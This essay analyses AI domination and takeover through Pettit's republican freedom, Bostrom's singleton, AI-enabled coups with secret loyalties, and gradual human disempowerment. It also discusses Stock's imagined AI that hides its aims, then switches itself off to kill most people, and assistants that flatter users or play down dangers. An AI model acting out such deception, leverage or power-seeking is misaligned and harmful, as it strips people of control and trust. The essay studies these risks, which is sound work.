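The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods, so that the master interferes with him less and less. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, the slave would become freer by getting better at keeping his master happy. Most people would say he was better off but no freer.

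Influence differs from domination because it leaves your options as they were. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, holds that a reward you can turn down adds an option and doesn't hinder any others. Dependence also differs from domination. A farmer depends on rain, and a drought can ruin her, but the rain has no will. If a company controlled the rain and could stop it whenever it liked, the company would dominate her.

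Pettit adds that a dominator must know it has the power. A system unaware of its power therefore couldn't dominate anyone, although people might still lose their influence to it. Pettit doesn't require the people being dominated to know, so a system aware of its power could dominate them for years without their noticing.

Pettit objects mainly to the power to interfere with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing your own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more basic wrong is being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes it, this relation holds only between individual human beings, and the stronger party can apparently end it by refusing to use or endorse its power. By that standard no machine could make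 anyone its inferior, however powerful it was, so Pettit's concept is more useful here.

### Rulers, zoos, pets and advisers

A superintelligent ruler that consults everyone, keeps them healthy and has never overruled them still dominates them on Pettit's definition, because it could overrule them. Some critics reply that people really want security from interference, and that a reliably kind ruler provides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterargument that people with a kind master still have a master, and that freedom requires reducing the master's power rather than improving the master's character. Such security also lasts only as long as the ruler stays kind, and a superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own character.

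Engineers might try to build an AI that could never want to harm people. Luck thinks such an AI could still be an agent, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. Whether the AI would dominate people depends on who controls the limits on what it can want. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can change them. An AI would be in Bob's position if people could inspect its limits and change them by an agreed process. If nobody could ever change them, people would have to live with any mistake the designers had made.

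A well-kept zoo dominates its animals and, because it has fences, also interferes with them. The animals may not want to leave, but this doesn't make them free. Pettit borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that if being free meant only that nothing stopped you from doing what you prefer, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Surveys of happy residents in the reserve would therefore measure their welfare but not their freedom. A pet with the run of the house has more room than a zoo animal, but it is still dominated because its owner can shut the door at any time.

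An adviser whose advice is always taken is a harder case. A patient who has followed her doctor's advice for 30 years may simply have a good doctor. She can refuse treatment or see someone else, so this is influence rather than domination. But Pettit counts misleading someone as interference, so a superintelligent adviser that could mislead her without risk of discovery could interfere at will in every choice she consulted it about. It would dominate her even if it had never lied. Her doctor could lie too, but second opinions, medical records and courts make that risky. An AI adviser would need similar checks, and they would work only if whoever carried them out could follow its reasoning.

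The philosopher Benjamin Lang has proposed a design for personal AI advisers, and Matthieu Queloz objected that others could use such advisers to manipulate people with less power. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that the design should prevent third parties from interfering if it is followed. This protection would still require someone to make companies follow the design.

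*Digital Domination* (2025) makes the stronger claim that AI already dominates its users. On Pettit's definition, this is more plausible for AI companies than for their models, because a company knows it can change what its product tells people. How serious the domination is depends on how easily users could do without the product.

### Whether a good master would be worth having

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but doubts that this would be so bad. He compares it with an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could remove. If domination is reason enough not to want a friendly superintelligence, it is also reason enough to hope that God doesn't exist, yet many people who value freedom hope that he does.

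Luck then describes two futures. In both, technology has made people so decadent that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, their AI can't act against human interests, and they destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future and concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as is compatible with having a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children could escape their parents' domination only by giving up things that matter more, including adequate care and intimacy.

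These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, but it is still a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children's rights improved family life because they reduced parents' arbitrary power. Children also grow up, and courts can remove them from bad parents, but no court would have authority over a superintelligence. The alien example works because Luck tells us that the AI is right. People living under such an AI would find it hard to tell whether it was right or sincerely mistaken.

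Luck's two futures also leave out an arrangement like Andrea's. People could authorise an AI in advance to block wars of aggression and keep a slow, public procedure for withdrawing that authority. This would protect the aliens less well, since a corrupt enough humanity could wait out the procedure, but it would give people time to reconsider without putting them under a permanent master. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

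### One machine ruler or many

Bostrom calls a world with a single highest decision-making agency a *singleton*. The agency has effective control over its domain and can prevent any threat to its supremacy. One way to create a singleton is to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take complete control of the world.

Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on how strongly an AI project's capability speeds up its own growth. Suppose the capability I of two projects grows according to dI/dt = k · I^p, with one project six months behind the other, and each project's first doubling takes a year. If p is 1/2, the leader is only about 9% ahead after ten years. If p is 1, it stays 41% ahead. If p is 2, it is 50% ahead after one year but six times as capable as the follower after 1.9 years. Nobody knows what ratio would be decisive, and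 the follower might also copy or steal the leader's work.

A project with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not conquer the world. Bostrom thinks an AI would have fewer reasons to hold back, partly because it wouldn't have to worry about its own staff disobeying.

Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a democratic world government or a set of self-enforcing global norms, and it might strictly limit its own power. On Pettit's view, whether it dominates the people under it depends on whether they could enforce those limits. If they couldn't, it would dominate them even if it kept to the limits, and its ability to prevent every threat to itself would make its mistakes very hard to reverse.

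The main alternatives involve many AI systems. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* compares three scenarios using Aristotle's classification of governments, which is based on how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good.

| Scenario | Who rules | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One AI or its owner | Philosopher king | Tyranny |
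| Multipolar | A few competing states or companies with AI | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many interdependent AIs, people and organisations | Polity (good rule by the many) | Mob rule |

A philosopher king counts as a good ruler by Aristotle's second question, which is about who benefits, but he still dominates his subjects by Pettit's standard if nobody can remove him.

In the multipolar scenario, Inoue expects competition to push each ruler to pursue its own interests and considers lasting cooperation very unlikely. Competition could still help ordinary people if they could easily leave one system for another, much as a worker with several job offers has less to fear from her boss. But having several rulers doesn't make people free if they can't choose between them or live without one.

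The ecosystem scenario comes from the Japanese AI alignment community, and Inoue traces it to a 2017 interview with the researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa. In this scenario, AIs, people and companies come to depend on one another, and Inoue expects this network to be about as robust as a natural ecosystem. Powerful AIs would have reasons to keep it stable, since a collapse would endanger their goals. Inoue thinks this is probably the most desirable of the three scenarios, but warns that opportunism, exhausted resources or spreading failures could ruin it.

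Under this argument, an AI has a reason to protect whatever it needs. People would be safe as long as they provided something that machines couldn't get more easily elsewhere. That would give them bargaining power, but not a right to protection. A natural ecosystem can also survive the loss of a species, so a robust network wouldn't necessarily protect everyone in it.

### Rulers who no longer need people

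Even an AI that never disobeyed the people controlling it could help them dominate everyone else. *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, a coup attempt by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than top human experts could remove a check on rulers. If machines did the fighting and administration, a ruler would no longer have to persuade people to do it. Davidson and his co-authors think the people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies are vulnerable.

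The report, published by the research organisation Forethought, identifies three things that would make a coup easier. Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to the person at the top. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, and these loyalties might be very hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and use them to gain power until a coup became possible.

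Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, describes three ways this could happen. Plotters might turn an existing army against the state, a private group might build its own armed forces, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. In the last case, soldiers or officials might never reach a point where they clearly had to decide whether to obey.

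Solving alignment might increase the danger of domination by people who control AI. An AI that reliably does what its operator intends is safer when the operator means well, but it is also what someone planning a coup would want. A developer's intentions may differ greatly from humanity's, and an aligned system could follow either.

A would-be ruler would still need chips, electricity, repairs and working supply lines. As long as people provide most of these, they can go on strike or commit sabotage. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, this check could last for some time. But a would-be ruler might only need to automate the police, the army and the officials who could stop a coup, as long as everyone else had to keep working.

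Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and sharing the most advanced systems among several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Sharing systems and using several suppliers could hinder a plotter, as soldiers' consciences might, because the plotter would have to gain control of several systems rather than one. However, if the suppliers all bought the same underlying model, a secret loyalty in that model could affect all their systems.

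A human takeover may also lead to a machine takeover. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power and would find it hard to use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself, leaving the would-be dictator as dominated as everyone else.

### People as masters of machines

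The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends human rule over machines in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argues that robots are tools that people own, and that people are responsible for what a robot does because they choose its goals and abilities. She was not defending human slavery, and she later regretted the title. Treating a robot as a person would divert care and money from actual people. It would also let manufacturers and owners blame the machine for their own decisions, an excuse that would be especially useful to someone running a country through AI.

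If machines can suffer or have interests of their own, owning them may be slavery in the ordinary sense. Pettit writes about people, but nothing in his definition of interference or of power at will requires the victim to be human. Designing machines to enjoy serving wouldn't make them free, much as a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to like prison.

Bryson replies that since people decide what robots are like, they should avoid building any they would have obligations to. This is consistent, but it requires developers to know which designs would produce a being with moral status. There is no generally accepted test for this, and companies are trying to build systems that can do as much as possible, so they might create such a being by accident. Her argument is much stronger for a warehouse robot than for a superintelligence, which might also be too capable for anyone to keep as a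 servant.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, adds on his site The Technium that being masters of machines would be "toxic to us" even if they didn't mind. He worries about the character of people who get used to giving orders to something that behaves like a person.

### Servants who think they are in charge

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Stock jokes that people may be wrong about who is serving whom. He imagines a moderately clever AI that wants more power stations, chips and rare earths. It could enslave people, but they might resist and do some damage. It would do better to persuade them that it was serving them, because they would then build everything it needed, carry its microphones in their pockets and give it control of their weapons. Stock says people are already doing all this, so a superintelligence would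 have no need to enslave them.

He also doubts that machines and people would have much to fight over, since machines do best in a cold vacuum and people need a warm, wet planet. This argument, like the one that sparing people would take few resources, is weaker while machines are still confined to Earth.

The joke ignores the difference between serving something's interests and being under its power. The engineers who build data centres today answer to managers, investors and customers, and no AI can punish them at will for stopping. An AI may benefit from their work without ruling them, much as wheat has benefited from farmers. Being useful to an AI would not protect people for long, because the human labour that makes rebellion unnecessary would lose its value once robots could do it, and Stock expects people to train robots to do everything people now do.

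Stock then describes how an AI could get rid of people, although he doesn't believe in such scenarios. It would wait a century while people came to rely on it for food, power, transport and friendship, then switch itself off. He imagines that 95% of people would die within months, and that the AI would later restart and hunt down the survivors. The restart is the least convincing part, because power stations and chip factories might not last for years without maintenance. But the story shows how dependence could give a machine control without a weapon. Once people knew that the AI could switch itself off, it could get its way by threatening to do so, and it would dominate them even if it never made the threat.

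### Human motives and human values

Attributing human motives to a machine (*anthropomorphism*) can be a factual mistake. Judging the future by human interests or human rule (*anthropocentrism*) is a different fault, because it is a value judgement that evidence about machines can't refute by itself.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find ways to achieve a goal, and that it doesn't determine the goal. In his view, people want status and power because evolution gave them those desires, and a machine wouldn't necessarily share them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador likewise wrote in 2019 that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.

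This is a good objection to many films, but the best-known advocates of the extinction argument largely agree with it. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, reported that Yudkowsky scoffed at the destructive robots of cinema and expected machine psychology to be quite unlike ours. His case rests on instrumental convergence, which treats power only as a means to other goals. A mining company that buys a valley's only water supply gains power over the villagers even if it has no wish to rule them.

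Pinker and LeCun can still dispute how often power would be useful enough to take, or how likely machines are to have goals that require it. But their objection doesn't apply to the argument about coups, because the people who plan coups do want to rule. A language model may also have human motives, since it learned from human writing, which contains plenty of ambition.

*Embracing The New Natural* makes both charges in its reading of *9*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Matrix*. In each film, the machine turns on people only after they have used it for violence or tried to shut it down, and people can be safe only if they control or kill it. The paper proposes that humans and machines should instead evolve together as partners, though it accepts that fears of an AI takeover have some basis. Its reading may explain where popular images of AI come from, but films can't show what real machines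 would do. Humans and machines could also evolve together while one side held all the power.

People can value human agency and object to having a master without wanting humans to rule everything. Luck suggests that it would be egregiously anthropocentric to wish that a wise and benevolent alien civilisation didn't exist merely because it could interfere with us. That seems right, but people who care about non-domination can welcome the aliens and still want each side to have some protection against the other.

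To be consistent, someone who objects to humanity becoming a pet should also be uneasy about the unchecked power people have over animals, and about owning machines if any of them turn out to have moral status. Anyone who condemned unchecked power only when humans were the victims could fairly be called anthropocentric.

Some conflicts would remain, as in Luck's story, where only an AI that can overrule people saves the aliens. But most political arrangements don't force that choice. A treaty could give people a veto over decisions about their own lives and territory, and give machines the rest of the solar system. People would then rule very little, but they would have no master either, as long as they could enforce the treaty.

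## Losing influence gradually, without a takeover

An agreement with machines would protect people only as long as people could enforce it. People have leverage over governments and companies today mainly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI filled those roles instead, people could lose that leverage without any machine or dictator seizing power.

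Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave this process its name. They mean a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and nobody has to plan it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
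2. People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour, attention and consent.
3. As AI supplies what people used to supply, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
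6. If this continues, people become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. People notice elections, but few think about what would happen to a government if its clerks, soldiers and taxpayers all stayed at home. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has ever seen a society whose government didn't depend on people in this way, so we may underestimate how much we benefit from that dependence. For the same reason, nobody can check directly how large the benefit is.

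### What each system needs from people

Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output. A café can sell coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines left people with plenty to do. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but people still had to decide which sums were worth doing, whereas AI might eventually do both.

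CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines a hammer manufacturer whose owner likes the staff. A rival replaces its workers with robots and sells cheaper hammers, so the owner has to do the same or go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues add that the expectation of automation could speed it up. If employers think AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to train people for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives them another reason to use AI. Comparative advantage might leave people with some paid work even if machines did everything better, though perhaps not at a wage they could live on.

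Culture has needed people to sustain and spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most of a culture's ideas. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, the press wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because people found it entertaining, so it isn't yet a case of culture spreading without people.

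States have needed people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. People who can't vote their rulers out can also riot. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and it could help a government predict unrest and stop it early. If AI also drafted and interpreted most laws, people might need AI to find out what the law required of them.

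Jan Kulveit told CBS News that states which no longer need their citizens are less likely to be democratic, and he compared them with today's oil states. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have very little say in how their country is run. The error obscures the possibility that people in an AI economy could end up in the same position. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. But it still needs its workers and taxpayers, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed them.

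### How a loss in one system spreads

Governments can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between these systems can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its profits to influence both the law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to lobby for weak rules and persuade the public that the change is good.

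Fixing one system can also worsen problems in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer need their taxes. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would also gain more power over what they read and watch.

These examples show that harm can spread, but not that it must spread faster than repairs. If voters still control the state, they can use it to protect their incomes, and secure incomes help them take part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect harm to spread faster because AI puts the same pressure on all three systems at once, so none would work well enough to repair the others. That seems plausible, but it depends on how quickly each system changes, which they don't estimate.

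### Losing influence while staying rich

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be at least as rich as before, but they influence less and less of what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the first can happen almost unnoticed. Suppose output grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 5%, and the government taxes all income at 30%.

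| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 50 |
| All other income | 40 | 950 |
| Tax from wages | 18 of 30 | 15 of 300 |

Total wages fall by only a sixth, roughly as much as they might in a bad recession. But if each unit of income counts as one vote on what the economy produces, workers' share of the votes falls from 60% to 5%. The government used to get most of its revenue from taxing wages and now gets a twentieth, so it could ignore a tax strike by workers. Income is only a rough guide to leverage, though. A few hundred irreplaceable technicians might be able to shut down a power grid, however small their share of national income.

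Rising prices could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Suppose workers used to spend 20 of their 60 units on food, housing and heating. If AI companies then bid for the same land and energy until these necessities tripled in price, workers would need 60 units to buy the same amount of them but would have only 50. Cheap entertainment and medicine wouldn't make up for that. Kulveit and his co-authors compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live within a system they neither understand nor influence, and think it could end in extinction.

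The farm comparison is slightly inaccurate, because farmers feed cattle to sell them. People the economy no longer needed would depend on charity, property or law.

### Owners, voters and honest assistants

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power. Income that doesn't go to workers goes to owners, and the owners are people unless the law lets AI systems own things. Owners could also use AI to invest as skilfully as any machine.

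In the example, suppose that workers also own a tenth of the assets that earn the other income. Their total income more than doubles, from 64 to 145, but their share of all income falls from 64% to 14.5%. To keep even a 60% share, they would have to own about 58% of those assets. Ownership could therefore keep many people comfortable without preserving their influence, and anyone who owned nothing would have neither comfort nor influence.

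Even people who own property might lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, who were powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. AI advisers might have told the aristocrats to sell their land and buy factories. But property also depends on a state that protects it. If the state stops, people who can't work have no way to recover, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

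Taxes could spread the wealth more widely. A 50% tax on non-wage income in the example would raise 475, nearly eight times the original wage bill. Whether the government kept paying it out would depend on the voters. Pensioners offer some hope, because elected governments treat them generously even though most of them no longer work. But they live among workers who are their children or expect to retire themselves, and who would object if the government stopped paying. Nobody knows whether votes would be as effective in a country where almost everyone was in the pensioners' position.

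*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also considers how the people at the very top would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful and aligned, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to agree on a way to stop it. The paper concedes that the process could concentrate power among very few people, but guesses that total human disempowerment with technical alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

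This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but people outside the few dozen could still lose theirs. It also assumes that leaders' assistants would serve the leaders personally. A government's AI might serve the institution instead, and the person nominally in charge might end up signing whatever it produced. British tax officials, for example, still collect money in the King's name, though he has no say in how it is spent. But earlier kings resisted losing their powers. Parliament had to fight a civil war and execute Charles I to establish that a king couldn't rule without it, which suggests that people with formal power notice when they are losing real power.

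Warnings might not help ordinary people much. The owner of the hammer company could know where automation was leading and still have to buy the robots. People may also choose assistants that don't warn them. The notes describe a future in which most customers prefer AI that plays down the danger, and see people who want the truth as a threat to their own standing.

Gradual disempowerment, unlike a sudden takeover, would give people time to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of AI. But responding gets harder the longer people wait, because they need influence to change institutions and would be losing it. *Position* therefore argues that governments should pass taxes on AI while they still have reasons to care what their citizens want.

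### Whether people would put up with it

These objections mostly concern incentives. Jedlička's August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, concerns the kind of society that the gradual scenarios presuppose. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the scenarios are implausible because the people in them watch their influence disappear and do hardly anything about it. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down.

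He proposes several social mechanisms that could do so. People act on what they believe about a technology, right or wrong, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. They also organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were.

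Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers and China's Communist Party keeps a tight hold on the economy, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and his co-authors put it. Within a country, people whose living depends on AI might defend it against those who had lost their jobs to it. Close attachment to AI could make some people loyal to their AI companions and others resentful of something that seemed to be running their lives.

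He calls the most dramatic version of this a *social singularity*, a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. Their reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation don't qualify by themselves. Because people would be reacting to an expectation, a social singularity could come before superintelligence and even prevent it, in which case predicting a technological singularity would have helped to stop it from happening.

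Kulveit and colleagues had given part of an answer a year earlier. They expect that governments with enough AI could predict and suppress unrest, and that countries keeping people in charge would be at a disadvantage. The most powerful economies might then be the ones where people have the least influence. They also discuss taxes, limits on AI ownership and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, so they don't treat the public as entirely passive. But they present limits on AI as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

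Jedlička makes a strong case that people would resist and a weaker one that they would succeed. He says himself that the weavers and farm workers often had only a short-lived effect. He also accepts that the future could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades. The timing of resistance probably matters most. The screenwriters could strike because the studios still needed them, but the same strike would achieve very little once the studios no longer needed them.

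### Delegation and jobs in 2026

The best recent data on how people defer to AI come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study used privacy-protecting software to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude on whether they might give users false beliefs, replace users' own moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

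Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, apparently sent them as written and came straight back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users also gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the suspicion that people won't always choose an assistant that protects their independence, and that training AI on users' approval may make the problem worse.

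Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The people sending feedback may have changed. The researchers mostly measured the risk of harm rather than actual harm, and their data came from a single company, where some of them work. Two of them also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they distinguish the problem it describes from the one they studied here. A person could think clearly in every conversation and still lose her job, her bargaining power and any effect on her government.

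OpenAI's count of the days its AI agents worked shows a lot of delegation, but it doesn't measure how many jobs disappeared. Job losses are also hard to interpret, because a company may blame AI for redundancies caused by its own bad decisions. Jedlička observes that whom the public blames may matter more politically than the true cause.

Labour's share of income has long been around 60%, with no sign of the collapse that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but stable wages wouldn't refute them. In a simple model they adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. A country on that path could have excellent employment figures until shortly before wages collapsed.

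Measuring influence directly would give better evidence. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. A low override rate could still be misleading, since people also override advice less often when it improves.

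### Free choices and shrinking influence

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled three ways people could lose their agency. AI could replace people in making a decision, join the group that decides, or choose which options people see. Boudreaux considers the third the most subtle. For example, a town council's AI might cut 200 proposals to a shortlist of three. The councillors could still debate and vote freely on those three without ever learning what the other 197 contained.

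People can lose influence without anyone deceiving or forcing them. A shopkeeper lets an AI manage her business because her competitors do. Her customers go wherever prices are lowest, and an official approves an AI's draft because it is better than his own. They all act for their own reasons and might well make the same choices again. Yet what they collectively want may have less and less effect on where their society goes. A person who refuses alone is left worse off and changes almost nothing.

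*The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, suggests that people who gradually lost their influence would be like passengers in a very nice car. It grants the objection that nobody is driving now, but argues that humans together still have more influence over the world than anything else does. The essay rejects the idea that humans must lose this position, but admits that it is hard to describe how they would stay in charge alongside far more intelligent machines.

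Handing decisions to AI isn't always a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI could carry out people's wishes better than people can, and that refusing its help might be a grave mistake. Much then depends on whether people could take the decisions back in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this as its test, since a legal right to switch off a system is of little use to a hospital that can't treat patients without it. The hospital would need staff who could still work without the system, equipment that didn't depend on it, and regular practice at switching over.

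All of this costs money, so a company that paid for it would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that companies should deliberately keep people involved at set points, even though this slows the work down. Few companies could afford to do so for long unless their competitors had to do it too. Requiring every company to do this would probably take a law, and people have a better chance of getting one while their government still needs their work and taxes.

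## What symbiosis between humans and machines means, and when it would last

Governments have had to take their citizens seriously partly because they needed them, and many writers hope that advanced machines would likewise keep needing people. These writers usually call this partnership symbiosis. In everyday English the word suggests a relationship that helps both sides, but biologists use it more broadly.

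### What biologists mean by symbiosis

The German botanist Heinrich Anton de Bary defined symbiosis in 1879 as "the living together of unlike organisms". As *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) explains, he meant any close, long-term relationship between species, including harmful ones. Some later writers used the word only for relationships that help both sides, but biologists have increasingly gone back to de Bary's meaning.

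A symbiosis is a *mutualism* if both partners gain, as bees and flowers do. In *commensalism* one partner gains and the other is hardly affected, as with barnacles on a whale. In *parasitism* one gains at the other's expense. A tapeworm may live in its host for years, so a relationship can be close and lasting without being good for both sides. In evolutionary biology, "gain" means only leaving more descendants, which a species can do while its members live badly.

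Partners also differ in how much they need each other. An *obligate* partner can't survive or reproduce alone, whereas a *facultative* one can. A relationship can be obligate on one side only, as with a tapeworm, which needs its host even though the host would be better off without it.

How a partner reaches the next generation also matters. Aphids carry bacteria that make nutrients for them, and mothers pass these bacteria to their young, so bacteria that help aphids breed leave more descendants. Most young corals instead pick up their algae from the seawater, and an alga can leave descendants even if the coral it lived in does not. Today's AI models are closer to the algae. Companies copy a model because it sells, whether or not its users do well, so a model could spread widely while harming its users.

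### Pacemakers, phones, cattle and coral

Much of the writing about human-machine symbiosis describes relationships that other terms fit better. In tool use, people use a device for their own purposes and the device gains nothing. In an extended mind, a device does part of a person's remembering or thinking. In domestication, one partner takes over much of the other's breeding and care. In fusion, the partners stop being separate organisms, as did the bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy.

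| | What each side gains | Whether they can part | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker and patient | The patient lives longer; the pacemaker gains nothing | Only by surgery, which may endanger the patient | A tool inside the body |
| Phone and user | The user gains memory and directions; the phone gains nothing | Yes, with some inconvenience | A tool, and perhaps part of the user's mind |
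| Cattle and farmers | Farmers get food; cattle leave more descendants | Farmers can give up cattle, but most cattle can't leave | Domestication, which is also a symbiosis |
| Coral and algae | The coral gets sugars; the algae get shelter and nutrients | The algae often can; the coral may starve | Mutualism without fusion |

Dependence alone doesn't make a symbiosis, as the pacemaker shows. Mark C. Taylor, a professor of religion who has type 1 diabetes, draws a stronger conclusion from a similar case. In *After The Human*, he writes that his life depends on an AI-operated device on his belt, and he describes people and technology as bound together "as parasite/host", with neither able to exist without the other. He needs the device, but it would lose nothing if he died. The company that makes it is a better candidate for a partner, because it gains from his business and may be able to change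 the software that keeps him alive.

A phone can be more closely joined to its user than a pacemaker is, even though it stays outside the body. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook could be part of a forgetful man's memory if he relied on it as other people rely on their brains. By the same argument, a phone might be part of its user's mind. But a part of your mind isn't a partner, because it has no interests that could conflict with yours.

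AI assistants are harder to classify. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) use *symbiotic cognition* to mean a person and an AI thinking as a coupled unit, each constraining the other. The person sets goals and judges what matters, while the AI finds patterns and explores alternatives. They distinguish this from extended cognition, in which an object extends one person's mind, and from distributed cognition, in which a larger group, such as a ship's crew, shares the thinking. Because the constraint must run both ways, a person who accepts whatever her assistant suggests doesn't meet their definition.

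*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) models one person, one AI and one environment. Through the person's prompts, the AI learns about the environment and about how she sees the environment, so its guesses become more plausible to her. She can check them only by looking at the environment herself. Her growing satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the relationship is a mutualism, since a parasite that flattered her could also satisfy her.

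A relationship can count as mutualism even when one side controls the other. More than a billion cattle are alive today, whereas their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. In evolutionary terms cattle have done extremely well, although farmers decide when they breed and when they die. A future in which machines bred and kept billions of people could count as mutualism in the same sense.

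### From Butler to Licklider

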